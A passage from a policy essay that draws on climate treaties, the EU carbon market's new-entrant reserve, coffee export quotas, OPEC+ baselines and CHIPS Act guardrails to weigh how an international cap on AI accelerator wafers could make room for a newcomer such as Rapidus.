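The Convention, like the Montreal Protocol, has no rule for graduation, when a country moves from a favoured class to the ordinary obligations. South Korea joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the main group of rich countries, in 1996 but never moved to Annex I. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also stayed outside Annex I. China still had no emissions limit when it overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006.

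The parties changed the annexes a few times. Malta and Cyprus moved to Annex I after joining the EU, and Turkey got itself removed from Annex II, which released it from the duty to pay. But a country that became rich had little reason to volunteer for a stricter class, and Article 21(7) of the Kyoto Protocol barred the parties from changing its target without its written consent.

### Targets that states set themselves

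The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced Kyoto's division with a requirement that every country submit a climate target every five years. Each new target should go further than the last, but the country chooses the type of target and how ambitious to make it. It must report its progress, but faces no penalty if it falls short.

Some differentiated treatment remains. Developed countries must provide finance, and they should set absolute targets for their whole economies, while developing countries may move towards such targets over time. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" set these targets, but American officials insisted on "should" because a binding duty might have needed the Senate's approval.

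This freedom brought in countries that had refused limits under Kyoto. In 2025 China announced its first absolute target, a cut of 7 to 10 per cent from its peak by 2035. But the national targets fall short of the parties' stated aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. UNEP estimated in 2025 that fully implementing them would lead to warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

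The old division survives mainly in disputes about money. In Baku in 2024, the parties set a goal of at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called for a total of $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. Developed countries had wanted China and the Gulf states to contribute, but the parties agreed only to encourage voluntary contributions from developing countries. India objected that $300 billion was far too little.

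At the 2025 conference in Belém, countries promised that by 2035 they would triple finance for adapting to climate change. A year later, in Antalya, they failed to agree on the baseline amount to be tripled or a clear way to track the promise, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

The Antalya conference ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall political agreement, mainly because of a dispute over fossil fuels. Talks on cutting emissions also ended without a decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Countries did agree on rules for two more years of talks on finance, including what developed countries owe. These talks have review dates in November 2027 and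 November 2028 but no new money attached (Libnanews, *COP31*).

### A joint ceiling for allied chip states

An arrangement like the EU's would help Rapidus because China would have to approve only the allies' total, not an exception for a Japanese company. China would divide its own ceiling among its chipmakers. The parties would therefore not need a rule that admitted Rapidus but excluded Chinese newcomers.

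The allies could not copy the EU's percentages, however, because Japan's baseline for AI accelerators would be zero. They would have to give Japan a fixed number of wafers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Taiwan, the United States and Japan agreed to stay at a joint total of 100,000 accelerator wafers a month, from baselines of 85,000, 15,000 and zero. If Japan received 6,000, enough for Rapidus's planned initial output, the other two would have to cut by 6 per cent, to 79,900 for Taiwan and 14,100 for the United States. If Japan received Rapidus's full 25,000, they would have to cut by a quarter, to 63,750 and 11,250. By comparison, the five growing EU countries needed only 2.3 per cent of the EU's joint baseline.

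The cuts would also be harder to make than they were in Europe. Germany could give up emissions that its factories were no longer producing, but TSMC would have to turn away customers. Taiwan would have another reason to refuse, since many Taiwanese believe the world's dependence on their chips helps protect them from China. The United States might support a larger share for Japan to reduce that dependence, but it would also want more room for Intel. The allies would also have to create substitutes for the EU's common budget, which had supported Portugal and Greece for years, and its courts, which could enforce the deal.

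China would probably insist on safeguards like those in Article 4. The allies' total and membership would have to stay fixed for the whole period. Otherwise, the allies could admit a country with spare quota and pass that quota to Rapidus. Even with these safeguards, China might refuse to freeze its own smaller output while its rivals rearranged a much larger total.

If the allies could not agree on a joint ceiling, the parties could adapt Iceland's exception for single plants. A state with less than, say, 1 per cent of world output could leave one new plant out of its total, up to a fixed number of wafers. Japan would qualify and the United States would not. If the parties also set a closing date for applications, they could calculate in advance how much the exception would raise world output.

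### Exemptions and pledges under a production cap

Japan is too rich to have a strong case for a general exemption like the one Kyoto gave developing countries. It could say that it had made almost none of the AI chips already in use, but so could nearly every other country.

An exemption with no end date would also defeat the cap. If Japan had no limit, TSMC could expand its Kumamoto site and make accelerators there that it was not allowed to make in Taiwan. The chips are so valuable for their weight that shipping costs would hardly matter. Production would move slowly at first, because a new plant takes years to build, but the cap would raise prices, which would help pay for the move. The parties could prevent this by exempting only Rapidus, but they would then have no control over how large Rapidus became.

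Self-set targets would also fail, because nothing would make them add up to the permitted total. Japan would base its target on Rapidus's business plan, the United States would count Intel's factories as well as TSMC's in Arizona, and China would claim enough to replace its imports. A weak climate target still reduces warming a little, whatever other countries do, but a chip cap meant to stop the United States and China from racing each other depends on each believing that the other will stay within its limit.

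Surplus quota could be a problem even with fixed targets. If the parties capped all advanced wafers and Intel's PC sales kept falling, Intel would be in Russia's position, with quota left over from a business that had shrunk. It could sell that quota or use it for accelerators. The parties could apply the Doha rule and cancel any quota above a company's recent output. But Rapidus has no recent output, so they would have to exempt quota set aside for plants not yet in production.

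## Reserves and revisable quotas for new producers

The European Union's carbon market has set quota aside for new plants since it opened in 2005. A new factory can claim from this reserve whether it is in Germany or Bulgaria, so a similar rule could cover latecomers in Japan and the United States. The International Coffee Agreements and the oil producers' group OPEC+ relied more on revising quotas as capacity changed, but the revisions were too slow or too small for some growing producers. The coffee quotas collapsed in 1989, and the United Arab Emirates left OPEC+ in 2026.

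A producers' cartel such as OPEC+ limits supply to raise prices, whereas a cap on CFCs or AI chips limits it to prevent harm. The coffee agreements also supported prices, though with the importing countries' consent, and their members suspended the quotas whenever prices rose far enough. A chip cap would have to stay in force when prices were high, because producers would then have the most to gain from exceeding it.

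### The reserve in the European carbon market

Companies in the EU scheme must hand over one allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. Governments auction about half of the allowances and give most of the rest to industrial plants for free, so that those plants do not lose business to countries without a carbon price. The reserve consists of free allowances, which save a new plant money, but a plant that receives none can still buy allowances and operate.

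| Period | Reserve for new plants |
|---|---|
| 2005–07 and 2008–12 | Set by each country, from under 1 per cent of its total to more than 5 per cent |
| 2013–20 | 5 per cent of the EU-wide total, or 780 million allowances, of which 300 million went to fund low-carbon technology |
| 2021–30 | 331.3 million at the start |

The latest figure, from the European Commission's *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), equals about seven months of the free allowances that existing plants were due to receive.

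For the years 2021–25, a new entrant was a plant that obtained its first emissions permit between July 2019 and June 2024. It then joined the list of existing plants for the next five years. Its free allowances depend on its own production:

free allowances = output × benchmark × exposure factor

The benchmark is the average emissions per unit of product at the cleanest tenth of plants in the industry. The exposure factor is 100 per cent for industries that could easily lose business abroad and at most 30 per cent for others. Suppose a new plant makes a million tonnes of a product with a benchmark of 0.7 and emits 800,000 tonnes. In an exposed industry it would get 700,000 allowances and have to buy 100,000, which would have cost about €6.5 million at the average auction price of 2024. With an exposure factor of 30 per cent it would have to buy 590,000, for about €38 million. The formula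 does not include the plant's past emissions, so it is no worse off than an older competitor.

The rules for 2013–20 also counted a plant as running only once it had operated at 40 per cent or more of its design capacity for 90 days. Officials then estimated its capacity from its two best months in that period. Since 2021 they have used actual output, normally from the first full calendar year.

### When the reserve runs out, and when it does not

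In the early years most countries gave newcomers free allowances in order of application, and those who applied after the reserve ran out had to buy theirs. Germany promised to buy allowances for newcomers if its reserve ran out. Italy's reserve for 2008–12 did run out, and the government later compensated the affected companies from auction revenue. In the example above, an empty reserve would raise the plant's bill to about €52 million a year, which might make it unprofitable, though it could still operate legally.

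The EU-wide reserve of 2013–20 had the opposite problem, because new and expanding plants claimed well under half of the 480 million allowances left after the technology fund had taken its part. Lawmakers built the next reserve from about 131 million allowances that nobody had received by 2020 and 200 million from the market stability reserve, which keeps surplus allowances off the market. Up to 200 million will return to the market stability reserve if newcomers have not used them by the end of 2030.

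Existing plants also draw on the reserve if their output, averaged over two years, rises by more than 15 per cent. If it falls by as much, they lose free allowances, which go into the reserve. The pandemic and the energy crisis reduced production so much that more allowances went in than came out. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)538* (2024) put the net cut in free allocation for 2021–25 at 112.2 million allowances. The Commission has since reported that the cut had reached 171.5 million by mid-2025.

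The EU found room for newcomers easily because heavy industry was shrinking. But AI chip production is growing, so established foundries would return little quota to a reserve. If the parties also banned trade in quota, a newcomer that found the reserve empty would have to wait.

### Coffee quotas based on past exports

The first International Coffee Agreement, signed in 1962, gave each exporting country a quota for sales to the importing members, which included the United States and most of Western Europe. The importers helped enforce the quotas, and from the mid-1960s their customs officers were supposed to refuse coffee without an official stamp. The US government accepted higher coffee prices partly because it feared that falling prices would help revolution spread from Cuba to the rest of Latin America.

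Brazil and Colombia sold about half of the world's coffee exports and wanted quotas based on past sales. African producers, whose share had grown to more than a quarter, wanted quotas that responded to demand for each type of coffee. The importers' participation persuaded the African producers to join even though they did not get the quotas they wanted. The first quotas started from each country's average exportable production over the previous four years.

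Later agreements tried to make the quotas more flexible. The 1983 agreement, reprinted in the Irish Treaty Series (2007), had a governing council of all members set a total for each year. After taking out the small exporters' part, the council was to divide the rest like this from October 1984:

quota = 70% of the rest × fixed share + 30% of the rest × share of verified stocks

With 50 million bags to divide, a country with a 4 per cent fixed share and 10 per cent of the stocks would get 2.9 million bags, compared with 2 million if only its fixed share counted. The stock-based part helped countries whose harvests had outgrown their quotas. It also rewarded them for growing coffee they could not sell, so the agreement limited any one country to 40 per cent of that part.

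In practice, members kept bargaining over the shares instead of using the formula to set them. Many countries had planted more coffee after prices rose in the late 1970s, yet Brazil's share was 30.3 per cent in 1982/83 and 30.5 per cent two years later. Indonesia's was 4.6 per cent in both years.

### Special terms for small exporters

The 1983 agreement gave a group of small exporters, including Haiti, Sierra Leone and Jamaica, a combined 4.2 per cent of the total, and each had a fixed percentage of that share. Countries with quotas of 100,000 bags or less did not have to spread their exports over the year as larger exporters did, and they were exempt from mid-year quota changes. Burundi and Rwanda had separate quotas in bags.

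If another small exporter joined, the council had to give it a quota and increase the 4.2 per cent proportionally. The larger exporters would give up a little of their share, so the existing small ones would not have to make room on their own. The rule guaranteed a newcomer some quota but did not specify how much.

Jamaica's experience shows how little that could be. It had been allowed to export up to 40,000 bags a year and had planned new planting in its Blue Mountain area on that basis. In 1982 the members cut its quota to 17,388 bags, the amount it was expected to export in 1982/83. Jamaica signed the next agreement under protest and announced it would ask for a larger quota. Malawi declared its quota inadequate for its "present and future production".

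The members based Jamaica's quota on a forecast for one year, although its plantings were meant to produce for many years. Rapidus plans to quadruple its output within a year of opening, so it would have the same problem if the parties used its first year of production as its minimum.

### Votes that protected the large exporters

Exporting countries had 1,000 votes on the coffee council and importing countries another 1,000. Each exporter received a few basic votes and the rest in proportion to its recent exports to members. Decisions on quotas needed two-thirds of the votes in each group. In 1986 Brazil had 252 votes and Colombia 142, so together they could block any quota allocation they disliked.

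Bates and Lien (1985), in *On the Operations of the International Coffee Agreement*, analysed the 1982 quotas as the outcome of such voting. They measured each country's power by its Shapley value, which reflects how often its votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose three countries have 50, 30 and 20 votes, and a proposal needs two-thirds to pass. It then needs the support of the largest country and at least one of the others. If the three join a coalition in random order, the largest supplies the decisive votes in four of the six orders and each of the others in one. The largest country therefore has two-thirds of the power by this measure, though it has only half the votes.

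In their working paper *A Note on the International Coffee Agreement* (1984), Bates and Lien tested this approach by checking whether the voting model correctly predicted which proposals passed and which failed. The Shapley value treats every coalition as equally likely, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. It probably understates the large coffee exporters' power, because Colombia usually supported Brazil.

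The voting rules also favoured the countries that already exported the most. A large quota let a country export more, its exports earned it votes, and those votes helped it defend its quota. A small producer with a growing harvest had to persuade the countries that would lose if its quota grew.

Brazil's coffee growers did not receive all the gains from the country's large quota. Some went to licensed exporters, who could buy coffee cheaply at home and sell it at the higher price in member countries, and some went to the government.

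### The breakdown of 1989

Growing producers did best when another country could not use its quota. In 1980, after civil war had cut Angola's exports, other countries received part of its share. In September 1986 seven exporters again asked for larger shares. Drought had left Brazil unable to fill its quota for 1986/87, but it did not want to give up share permanently over one bad harvest.

The shortage had pushed prices up so far that members suspended the quotas early that year. They restored them in October 1987, still without settling the dispute over shares. The United States and several Central American producers wanted larger quotas for mild arabica beans, which drinkers in rich countries increasingly preferred. Brazil refused to cut its share to make room. Exporters were also selling surplus coffee to countries outside the agreement at a steep discount, which angered American buyers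 who had to pay full price.

The members could not agree on new terms, and on 4 July 1989 they suspended the quotas for good. Coffee prices fell by almost half within months. In a bulletin that July, Bernhard Rothfos, a large German coffee trader, blamed the agreement's failure on its inability "to adapt to changing market conditions", according to Global Coffee Report's *information central*. Traders had an interest in a free market, but the shares of the 1980s support the complaint.

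American support had also weakened because Washington was less afraid of communism in Latin America by 1989, so a better formula might not have saved the agreement. But it would have removed one of the main quarrels, and it would soon have been needed anyway. Vietnam grew from a minor exporter in 1989 to second only to Brazil about a decade later, and quotas based on past exports would have left almost no room for it.

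### How the Emirates won a higher oil baseline

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), founded in 1960, formed a wider group called OPEC+ with Russia and other producers in 2016. OPEC+ calculates each member's output cuts or increases from that member's baseline. Members that have added capacity want higher baselines, while some African members have lost capacity and want to avoid lower ones (Lawler, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025, *OPEC+ Adopts Plan for 2027 Baselines Ahead of July Output Hike Talks*).

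The UAE's baseline was about 3.17 million barrels a day, its output in October 2018. By 2021 it had invested heavily in new capacity and was leaving much of it idle. That July it refused to extend the group's agreement unless its baseline rose to about 3.8 million. The members compromised on 3.5 million from May 2022.

Other members then claimed increases. Saudi Arabia and Russia each received 500,000 barrels a day, and Iraq and Kuwait 150,000 each. Together, the four gained nearly four times the UAE's 332,000. Britain and the United States had received new battleships in about the same proportion when Japan kept the *Mutsu*. An oil cartel can raise baselines and offset the effect on supply with a larger percentage cut. A treaty with a fixed total would have to make the same kind of cut, and everyone who did not get an increase would lose.

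Two later deals raised the UAE's production target by 200,000 and 300,000 barrels a day, the second in stages, but its capacity grew faster. Varghese's *How much control does OPEC still have over oil prices* puts capacity at 4.85 million barrels a day, with a goal of 5 million by 2027. The baseline was still about 3.5 million. The US Energy Information Administration's estimate of effective capacity was lower, at 4.2 million, according to PortNews' *UAE exit cuts OPEC+ share of global crude output* (2026). Production averaged 3.4 million in 2025, so between 0.8 and 1.45 million barrels a day of capacity stood idle, depending on which estimate is right.

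### An audit of oil capacity

In May 2025 OPEC+ decided to set its 2027 baselines by assessing what each member could produce. Ministers approved the method on 30 November, and the Saudi energy minister called it the "most important and most transparent" decision for determining production levels (Choukeir and Abdallah, 2025, *OPEC+ meeting's outcome a turning point, Saudi energy minister says*). The assessment was to run from January to September 2026.

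The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton assessed most members' production capacity. Other firms assessed Russia and Venezuela, while Iran supplied its own figures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026). Sanctions make it hard for an American company to work in some of these countries, but the exceptions give other members a reason to doubt the results.

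The UAE did not wait for them, and announced on 28 April 2026 that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. The government cited a review of its "current and future capacity" (Qazinform's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC & OPEC+* (2026)). An audit would probably have favoured the UAE, so it may have left because it doubted that ministers would turn a higher capacity figure into a higher quota. It also had other reasons to leave. Simon Flowers of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, quoted in Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026), said the quota dispute reflected deeper political tensions with Saudi Arabia.

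The UAE's departure reduced OPEC+'s share of world crude production from about 46 to 42 per cent, on 2025 figures. In September the country pumped 3.917 million barrels a day, 470,000 more than its May quota would have allowed (MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026)). The national oil company disputes that figure, and the International Energy Agency's estimate is higher. The increase came even though the war with Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

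Audits can also drive out members whose capacity has fallen. Consultants' estimates led OPEC+ to give Angola a target of 1.11 million barrels a day for 2024. Angola had wanted 1.18 million and left the group.

On 29 November 2026 the remaining members approved the capacity results as the reference for their 2027 baselines but set no new quotas. Some governments asked for more talks with the consultants, and these talks are to end by March. Ministers plan to decide on production levels on 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allows (Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas*). Iraq objects that its result, 4.92 million barrels a day, is too low.

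The old quotas continue until then. Waters reports in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* that members rolled them over for three months. Seven large producers, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, set their own monthly targets within the group and had announced none beyond December, according to Libnanews. OPEC+ will therefore still be deciding how to use the assessment two years after ordering it.

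### Three rules under the same total

The three producers from the first example show how these rules differ. A makes 90 units and has no spare capacity. B makes 10 but could make 40, which is roughly Intel's position. C, like Rapidus, makes nothing and has a plant designed for 20. The total stays at 100, and any producer that would otherwise get less than 5 gets a quota of 5.

| Rule | A | B | C |
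|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Reserve of 20, all claimed by C | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Minimum quota of 5 | 85.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Shares by audited capacity, before C's plant works | 69.2 | 30.8 | 0 |
| Shares by audited capacity, once C's plant works | 60 | 26.7 | 13.3 |

A reserve suits C best because it exists before C produces anything. It would have to be restricted to producers without a baseline, because the EU lets existing plants claim from its reserve when they raise output, and under that rule B could use up the reserve while C was still trying to make its plant work.

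The minimum quota is the easiest to administer and costs A the least. It suits coffee growers, who can sell a few thousand bags at a profit, but a chip plant has such high fixed costs that selling a quarter of its planned output might not keep it in business.

Basing quotas on audited capacity gives B three times its frozen quota, but B has customers for only 10 units. Unless it finds more, about 21 units of its quota will go unused while A turns customers away. The 1983 coffee agreement addressed this problem by requiring a country that could not fill its quota to say so, which let others export the difference in the same year. If the country did not report the shortfall, the council added the unused amount to the next year's quotas and gave it only to countries that had reported honestly.

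### Rapidus needs a reserve before it needs an audit

A share set aside in advance and closed to companies that already make AI accelerators would serve Rapidus best. The EU's old 90-day test would be a reasonable model for releasing it. But a requirement to run at 40 per cent of design capacity could be too strict for a foundry that is still improving its process and looking for customers, so the parties might release the quota in smaller steps.

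The rule should apply automatically. Japan would have no vote on a council like the one in the MIRI draft, and growing coffee producers could not win larger shares even though they had votes. If Rapidus had to ask for quota each year, its customers and lenders could not rely on the company getting it.

A reserve would help Rapidus only once. If it later built a second plant, it would already have a baseline and would have to compete with everyone else for more quota. It would then need its baseline revised periodically, as the UAE did.

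### Intel would gain from an audit, if auditors could agree

Intel would do best if quotas were revised according to audited capacity, because it could receive quota before winning outside customers. A reserve for companies without a baseline might exclude Intel, since it could be making a small number of its own accelerators by then.

Auditors would find Intel's capacity harder to assess than an oilfield's, because the same chip line can make server processors or AI accelerators. If Intel counted all its advanced lines as accelerator capacity, TSMC could do the same with its smartphone lines, and Intel's share would be much smaller than it expected. To prevent this, the auditors could count only lines on which a company had qualified an accelerator design, meaning it had shown that the line could make the chip reliably.

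Revising quotas by capacity would also encourage companies to build plants just to claim quota. Idle wells mainly cause quarrels within OPEC+, but idle chip plants would add to the danger of a sudden withdrawal, which Scher and colleagues fear. The parties could limit that danger by counting only capacity they had approved before construction began. Intel would then keep its claim for the plants it is building now but would need permission for the next one, and China would have a say in that decision.

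## Comparing the devices under an illustrative cap on AI wafers

Approving plants in advance would settle who may claim quota, but how much a newcomer received would still depend heavily on the device. An example with invented figures helps compare the amounts. Suppose states cap world output at 100,000 AI wafers a month, counting only wafers that carry the logic dies of AI accelerators, and established producers hold the entire quota. An entrant is finishing a plant whose output would follow Rapidus's planned growth, from 6,000 wafers a month at first to 25,000 within about a year. Assume for now that all of these are AI wafers.

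### How 100,000 wafers compares with real output

The cap in the example is probably close to what the industry made in 2026 and about three times what it made in 2025.

The 2025 figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. According to its *Methodology*, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about $7 billion worth of logic wafers for their accelerators that year. At Epoch's median prices of $17,500 to $19,000 a wafer, that is 31,000 to 33,000 wafers a month. Another Epoch estimate, which allows more time between making a wafer and selling the chip, gives 32,000 to 35,000 a month. Epoch's *AI Chip Components* does not track Huawei, Meta, Microsoft and several other designers, so world output was somewhat higher.

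The figure for 2026 is rougher. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites estimates from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, that AI-related wafers make up just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will make up 86 per cent in 2027. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* puts that output at about 150,000 wafers a month, so nearly 90,000 would be for AI. That could be too high, because "AI-related" may cover more than accelerators, or too low, because it leaves out accelerators made on older processes.

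Because output is growing so fast, the choice of reference year matters a great deal. A freeze at the 2025 level would set the cap near 33,000 wafers a month, and the entrant's full plan would add about three-quarters to that, compared with a quarter for a cap of 100,000. If SemiAnalysis's forecast is right and TSMC reaches the 180,000 that Wccftech expects, AI could take about 155,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers a month in 2027. A cap of 100,000 would then force established producers to cut by more than a third, even before making room for a newcomer.

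### What each device would give the entrant

All figures are AI wafers a month.

| Device | Entrant | Established producers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Right to grow by 5 per cent | 0 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| Allowance for the unfinished plant, at opening | 6,000 | 100,000 | 106,000 |
| Allowance for the unfinished plant, at full capacity | 25,000 | 100,000 | 125,000 |
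| Reserve of 5 per cent inside the cap | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Ten-year delay | No limit (25,000 planned) | 100,000 | 125,000 or more |

The table leaves out payments and guaranteed chip supplies, because they do not change the entrant's quota.

A percentage growth right would help the entrant no more than a freeze, because the entrant has no baseline output for the 5 per cent to apply to. The right would raise the total by 5,000 wafers and give all of them to companies that already had quota. A very small baseline would help only slightly. If Intel Foundry had made 1,000 AI wafers a month in the reference year, it could add 50.

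The allowance for the unfinished plant gives the entrant everything it planned. The allowance raises the total by 6 per cent when the plant opens and by 25 per cent when it reaches full capacity. Established producers keep their quotas, although the extra supply might lower their prices.

The reserve keeps the total at 100,000 wafers by cutting established producers by 5 per cent. The entrant gets 5,000 wafers, which is most of what it needs to open but only a fifth of its planned capacity. Filling the plant would require a reserve of 25 per cent.

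The delay has much the same effect as the allowance at first, but it sets no ceiling on the entrant's output. If the entrant reached 25,000 wafers a month by the end of its first year and stayed there, it would make about 2.9 million wafers in ten years, compared with 12 million under the cap. A second plant of the same size, running for the last five years, would raise the entrant's total to 4.4 million, adding 37 per cent to the capped amount. If the parties then based its quota on its latest output, it would have a permanent claim to 50,000 wafers a month.

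### A plant that makes mostly other chips

Rapidus expects its first chips to go into products such as cars and robots, so it may use only part of its capacity for AI. If that part is a fifth, the allowance adds 1,200 AI wafers a month at opening, which raises the total by 1.2 per cent, and 5,000 at full capacity, which raises it by 5 per cent. A 5 per cent reserve could instead cover all of the plant's AI work without raising the total.

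But the AI share could change later. If the parties set the allowance at 25,000 wafers because that was the size of the plant, the owner could switch the other 20,000 to accelerators without breaking the treaty. SemiAnalysis calculates that switching a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for phones could yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, as The Decoder reports. To prevent such a switch, the parties would have to set the allowance at 5,000 AI wafers, whatever the size of the plant.

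Inspectors would also need a way to recognise an AI wafer. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, current AI chips are easy to tell from other chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI models. The manufacturer adds the memory only after cutting up the wafer, so inspectors inside the plant would have to identify AI wafers by the design of the chip. The definition of an AI wafer would have to be updated as designs change.

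Even 25,000 AI wafers might not produce 25 per cent more accelerators. In 2025 the four designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI concluded that memory and packaging were the main limits on production. If memory is still scarce when the entrant opens, some of its chips will displace other companies' chips. But this displacement is less certain than it was in 2025, because SemiAnalysis expected TSMC's 3-nanometre lines to run beyond their normal capacity in the second half of 2026.

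### Growth limits already in US law

American law already limits how much some companies may expand chip plants in certain countries. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in aid for chipmaking in the United States. Any company that accepts an award must agree not to materially expand chip production in a "foreign country of concern" for ten years from the award date. These countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. The condition also covers other companies in the recipient's corporate group.

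*Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (Federal Register, September 2023), the Commerce Department's final rule, sets out the details of these "guardrails". For logic chips, "legacy" means the 28-nanometre generation or older, far behind the processes that make AI accelerators.

| Plant in a country of concern | Growth allowed over ten years |
|---|---|
| Existing plant, any kind of chip | 5 per cent |
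| Existing plant for legacy chips | 10 per cent |
| New plant or larger expansion for legacy chips | No fixed limit, if at least 85 per cent of output by value goes into products used in that country |
| Any other new plant | None |

Officials measure a fabrication plant's capacity in wafer starts per year. Companies had asked for an annual figure so that one unusually busy month would not count against them. Their agreement with the government records a baseline capacity, based on the plant's history, from which growth is measured.

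Extra output counts as expansion only if it comes from a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space. The draft rule had also counted new equipment, but companies objected that they upgrade machines all the time. The department accepted that cleanroom space is a good guide to capacity. Cleanroom space does not normally fluctuate as monthly wafer starts do, and it is much easier to monitor.

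The rule originally defined expansion as growth at "an existing facility", which seemed to leave new plants without any limit. Within three months, on 28 December 2023, the department corrected this with an amendment in the Federal Register that added "any construction of a new facility". The 5 and 10 per cent limits still stood in October 2025, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology last updated its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

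A company that breaks the condition may have to repay its whole award. The department can instead negotiate measures to reduce the risk to national security. This is much simpler than a treaty, because the government is enforcing a contract with companies that chose to take its money.

### How to measure an allowance

Percentage limits work badly for new plants. A percentage of past output gives the entrant in the example no allowance, while the first version of the guardrails, before the correction of December 2023, seemed to set no limit on a new plant. Plants with no past output therefore need a separate rule.

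The guardrails contain such a rule for plants that a company is still equipping, expanding or modernising. The Secretary of Commerce may treat such a plant as an existing one and record its planned capacity, or a lower figure, in the agreement. In the example, the parties could record 25,000 wafers for the entrant, or 6,000, or 5,000 for AI alone. But the guardrails leave the choice to the Secretary, and China would hardly let an American official decide how much an American or Japanese company could make. The parties to a treaty would therefore have to agree on the figure themselves.

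They would also have to state whether a percentage applied once or every year. NIST counts growth over the whole ten years, so its 5 per cent limit comes to about half a per cent a year. In the example, a single 5 per cent increase would raise the cap from 100,000 wafers to 105,000, while a 5 per cent increase every year would raise it to about 163,000 after ten years.

A treaty could not measure an AI allowance by cleanroom space alone, because a plant can switch from car chips to accelerators without adding space, and newer machines may produce more wafers in the same room. The treaty could use cleanroom size as an outer limit, since new buildings are easy to see, and count AI wafers separately within it.

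Another difficulty, which also arose with the 85 per cent test, is knowing where chips end up. Chipmakers told the department that they often sell to distributors or device makers and do not know. The department replied that chipmakers could develop ways to find out. A plant owner that promised to use only a fifth of its wafers for AI would have to develop them too, although it could at least tell from the designs which chips were accelerators.

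### The plant outlasts the concession

The plant an allowance made possible will still be there even if the allowance expires on a fixed date. When US officials assessed the guardrails, they similarly expected chipmakers to keep running American plants even if the government took back its subsidy, because so much of the cost comes from building the plant. They also assumed that companies rarely build without customers waiting. Rapidus has no large order, but the Japanese government would have its own reasons to keep the plant open.

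This makes a generous allowance hard to reverse. If chips last five years, as assumed earlier, the chips in use represent five years of production. The cap would hold that stock at 6 million wafers' worth, and the entrant's full output would raise it to 7.5 million. Even if the plant stopped making accelerators on the day its allowance ended, the extra chips would take another five years to wear out. If the entrant's government left the treaty instead, it would already have a working plant, which the MIRI draft's limits on equipment are meant to prevent.

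Yet established producers already have far more capacity they could switch to AI. Epoch estimates that world output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers was about 360,000 a month in the last quarter of 2025. If the treaty capped AI at 100,000 of those, the other 260,000 would still go into phones and other products. Companies could switch many of these to accelerators if the treaty collapsed and they could get the memory. The entrant's plant would add 25 per cent to the capped total but only about 7 per cent to the full 360,000.

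The 7 per cent is still important because Rapidus would give Japan an advanced plant in the country and under Japanese control, and other members would have one more government to worry about. The objection is therefore serious for a treaty written on the expectation that some members will leave. It is weaker against 5,000 wafers from a reserve than against a delay with no ceiling.

### What a refusal would cost

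A treaty that gives the entrant no allowance keeps the world total at 100,000 wafers a month only if the entrant's government joins. If that government stays out and the plant reaches 25,000 wafers a month, the world total is 125,000, the same as with a full allowance, but nobody inspects the plant.

A simple calculation shows when a concession would be worth making. Let *p* be the chance that the government refuses to join a treaty that gives it nothing, and *q* the number of AI wafers it would then make each month. Suppose an allowance of *a* wafers on top of the cap would certainly persuade it to join. The expected totals are:

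without the allowance: 100,000 + *p* × *q*

with the allowance: 100,000 + *a*

The allowance gives the lower total if *p* is greater than *a* ÷ *q*. The table shows how likely a refusal would have to be for this to hold.

| Allowance | Output outside the treaty: 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | More than 50 per cent | More than 20 per cent | More than 10 per cent |
| 25,000 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | More than 50 per cent |

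A small allowance is worth making even if refusal is fairly unlikely. An allowance for the whole plant would reduce expected output only if the government would otherwise build well beyond its present plan. Even if it didn't reduce output, the parties might accept it because they could then inspect the plant. If they considered an uninspected wafer twice as dangerous as an inspected one, the full allowance would be worthwhile when *q* was 25,000 and the chance of refusal was above 50 per cent.

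The result depends heavily on what the state could make outside the treaty. Rapidus relies on a lithography machine from the Netherlands and a process from IBM, so Japan could not easily run the plant against the wishes of the treaty's members. The If Anyone Builds It notes suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting their AI chips or using their AI models. China has fewer foreign suppliers to lose and is developing domestic ones, so its threat to stay out is more credible.

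If Japan stayed out of a treaty, it could do more damage as a supplier than through Rapidus's output. It is a major supplier of chipmaking equipment and materials, and other outsiders might be able to buy from it. That would weaken the treaty even if Rapidus never made an AI wafer. This gives the other parties a better reason to make room for Rapidus than the company's own output does.

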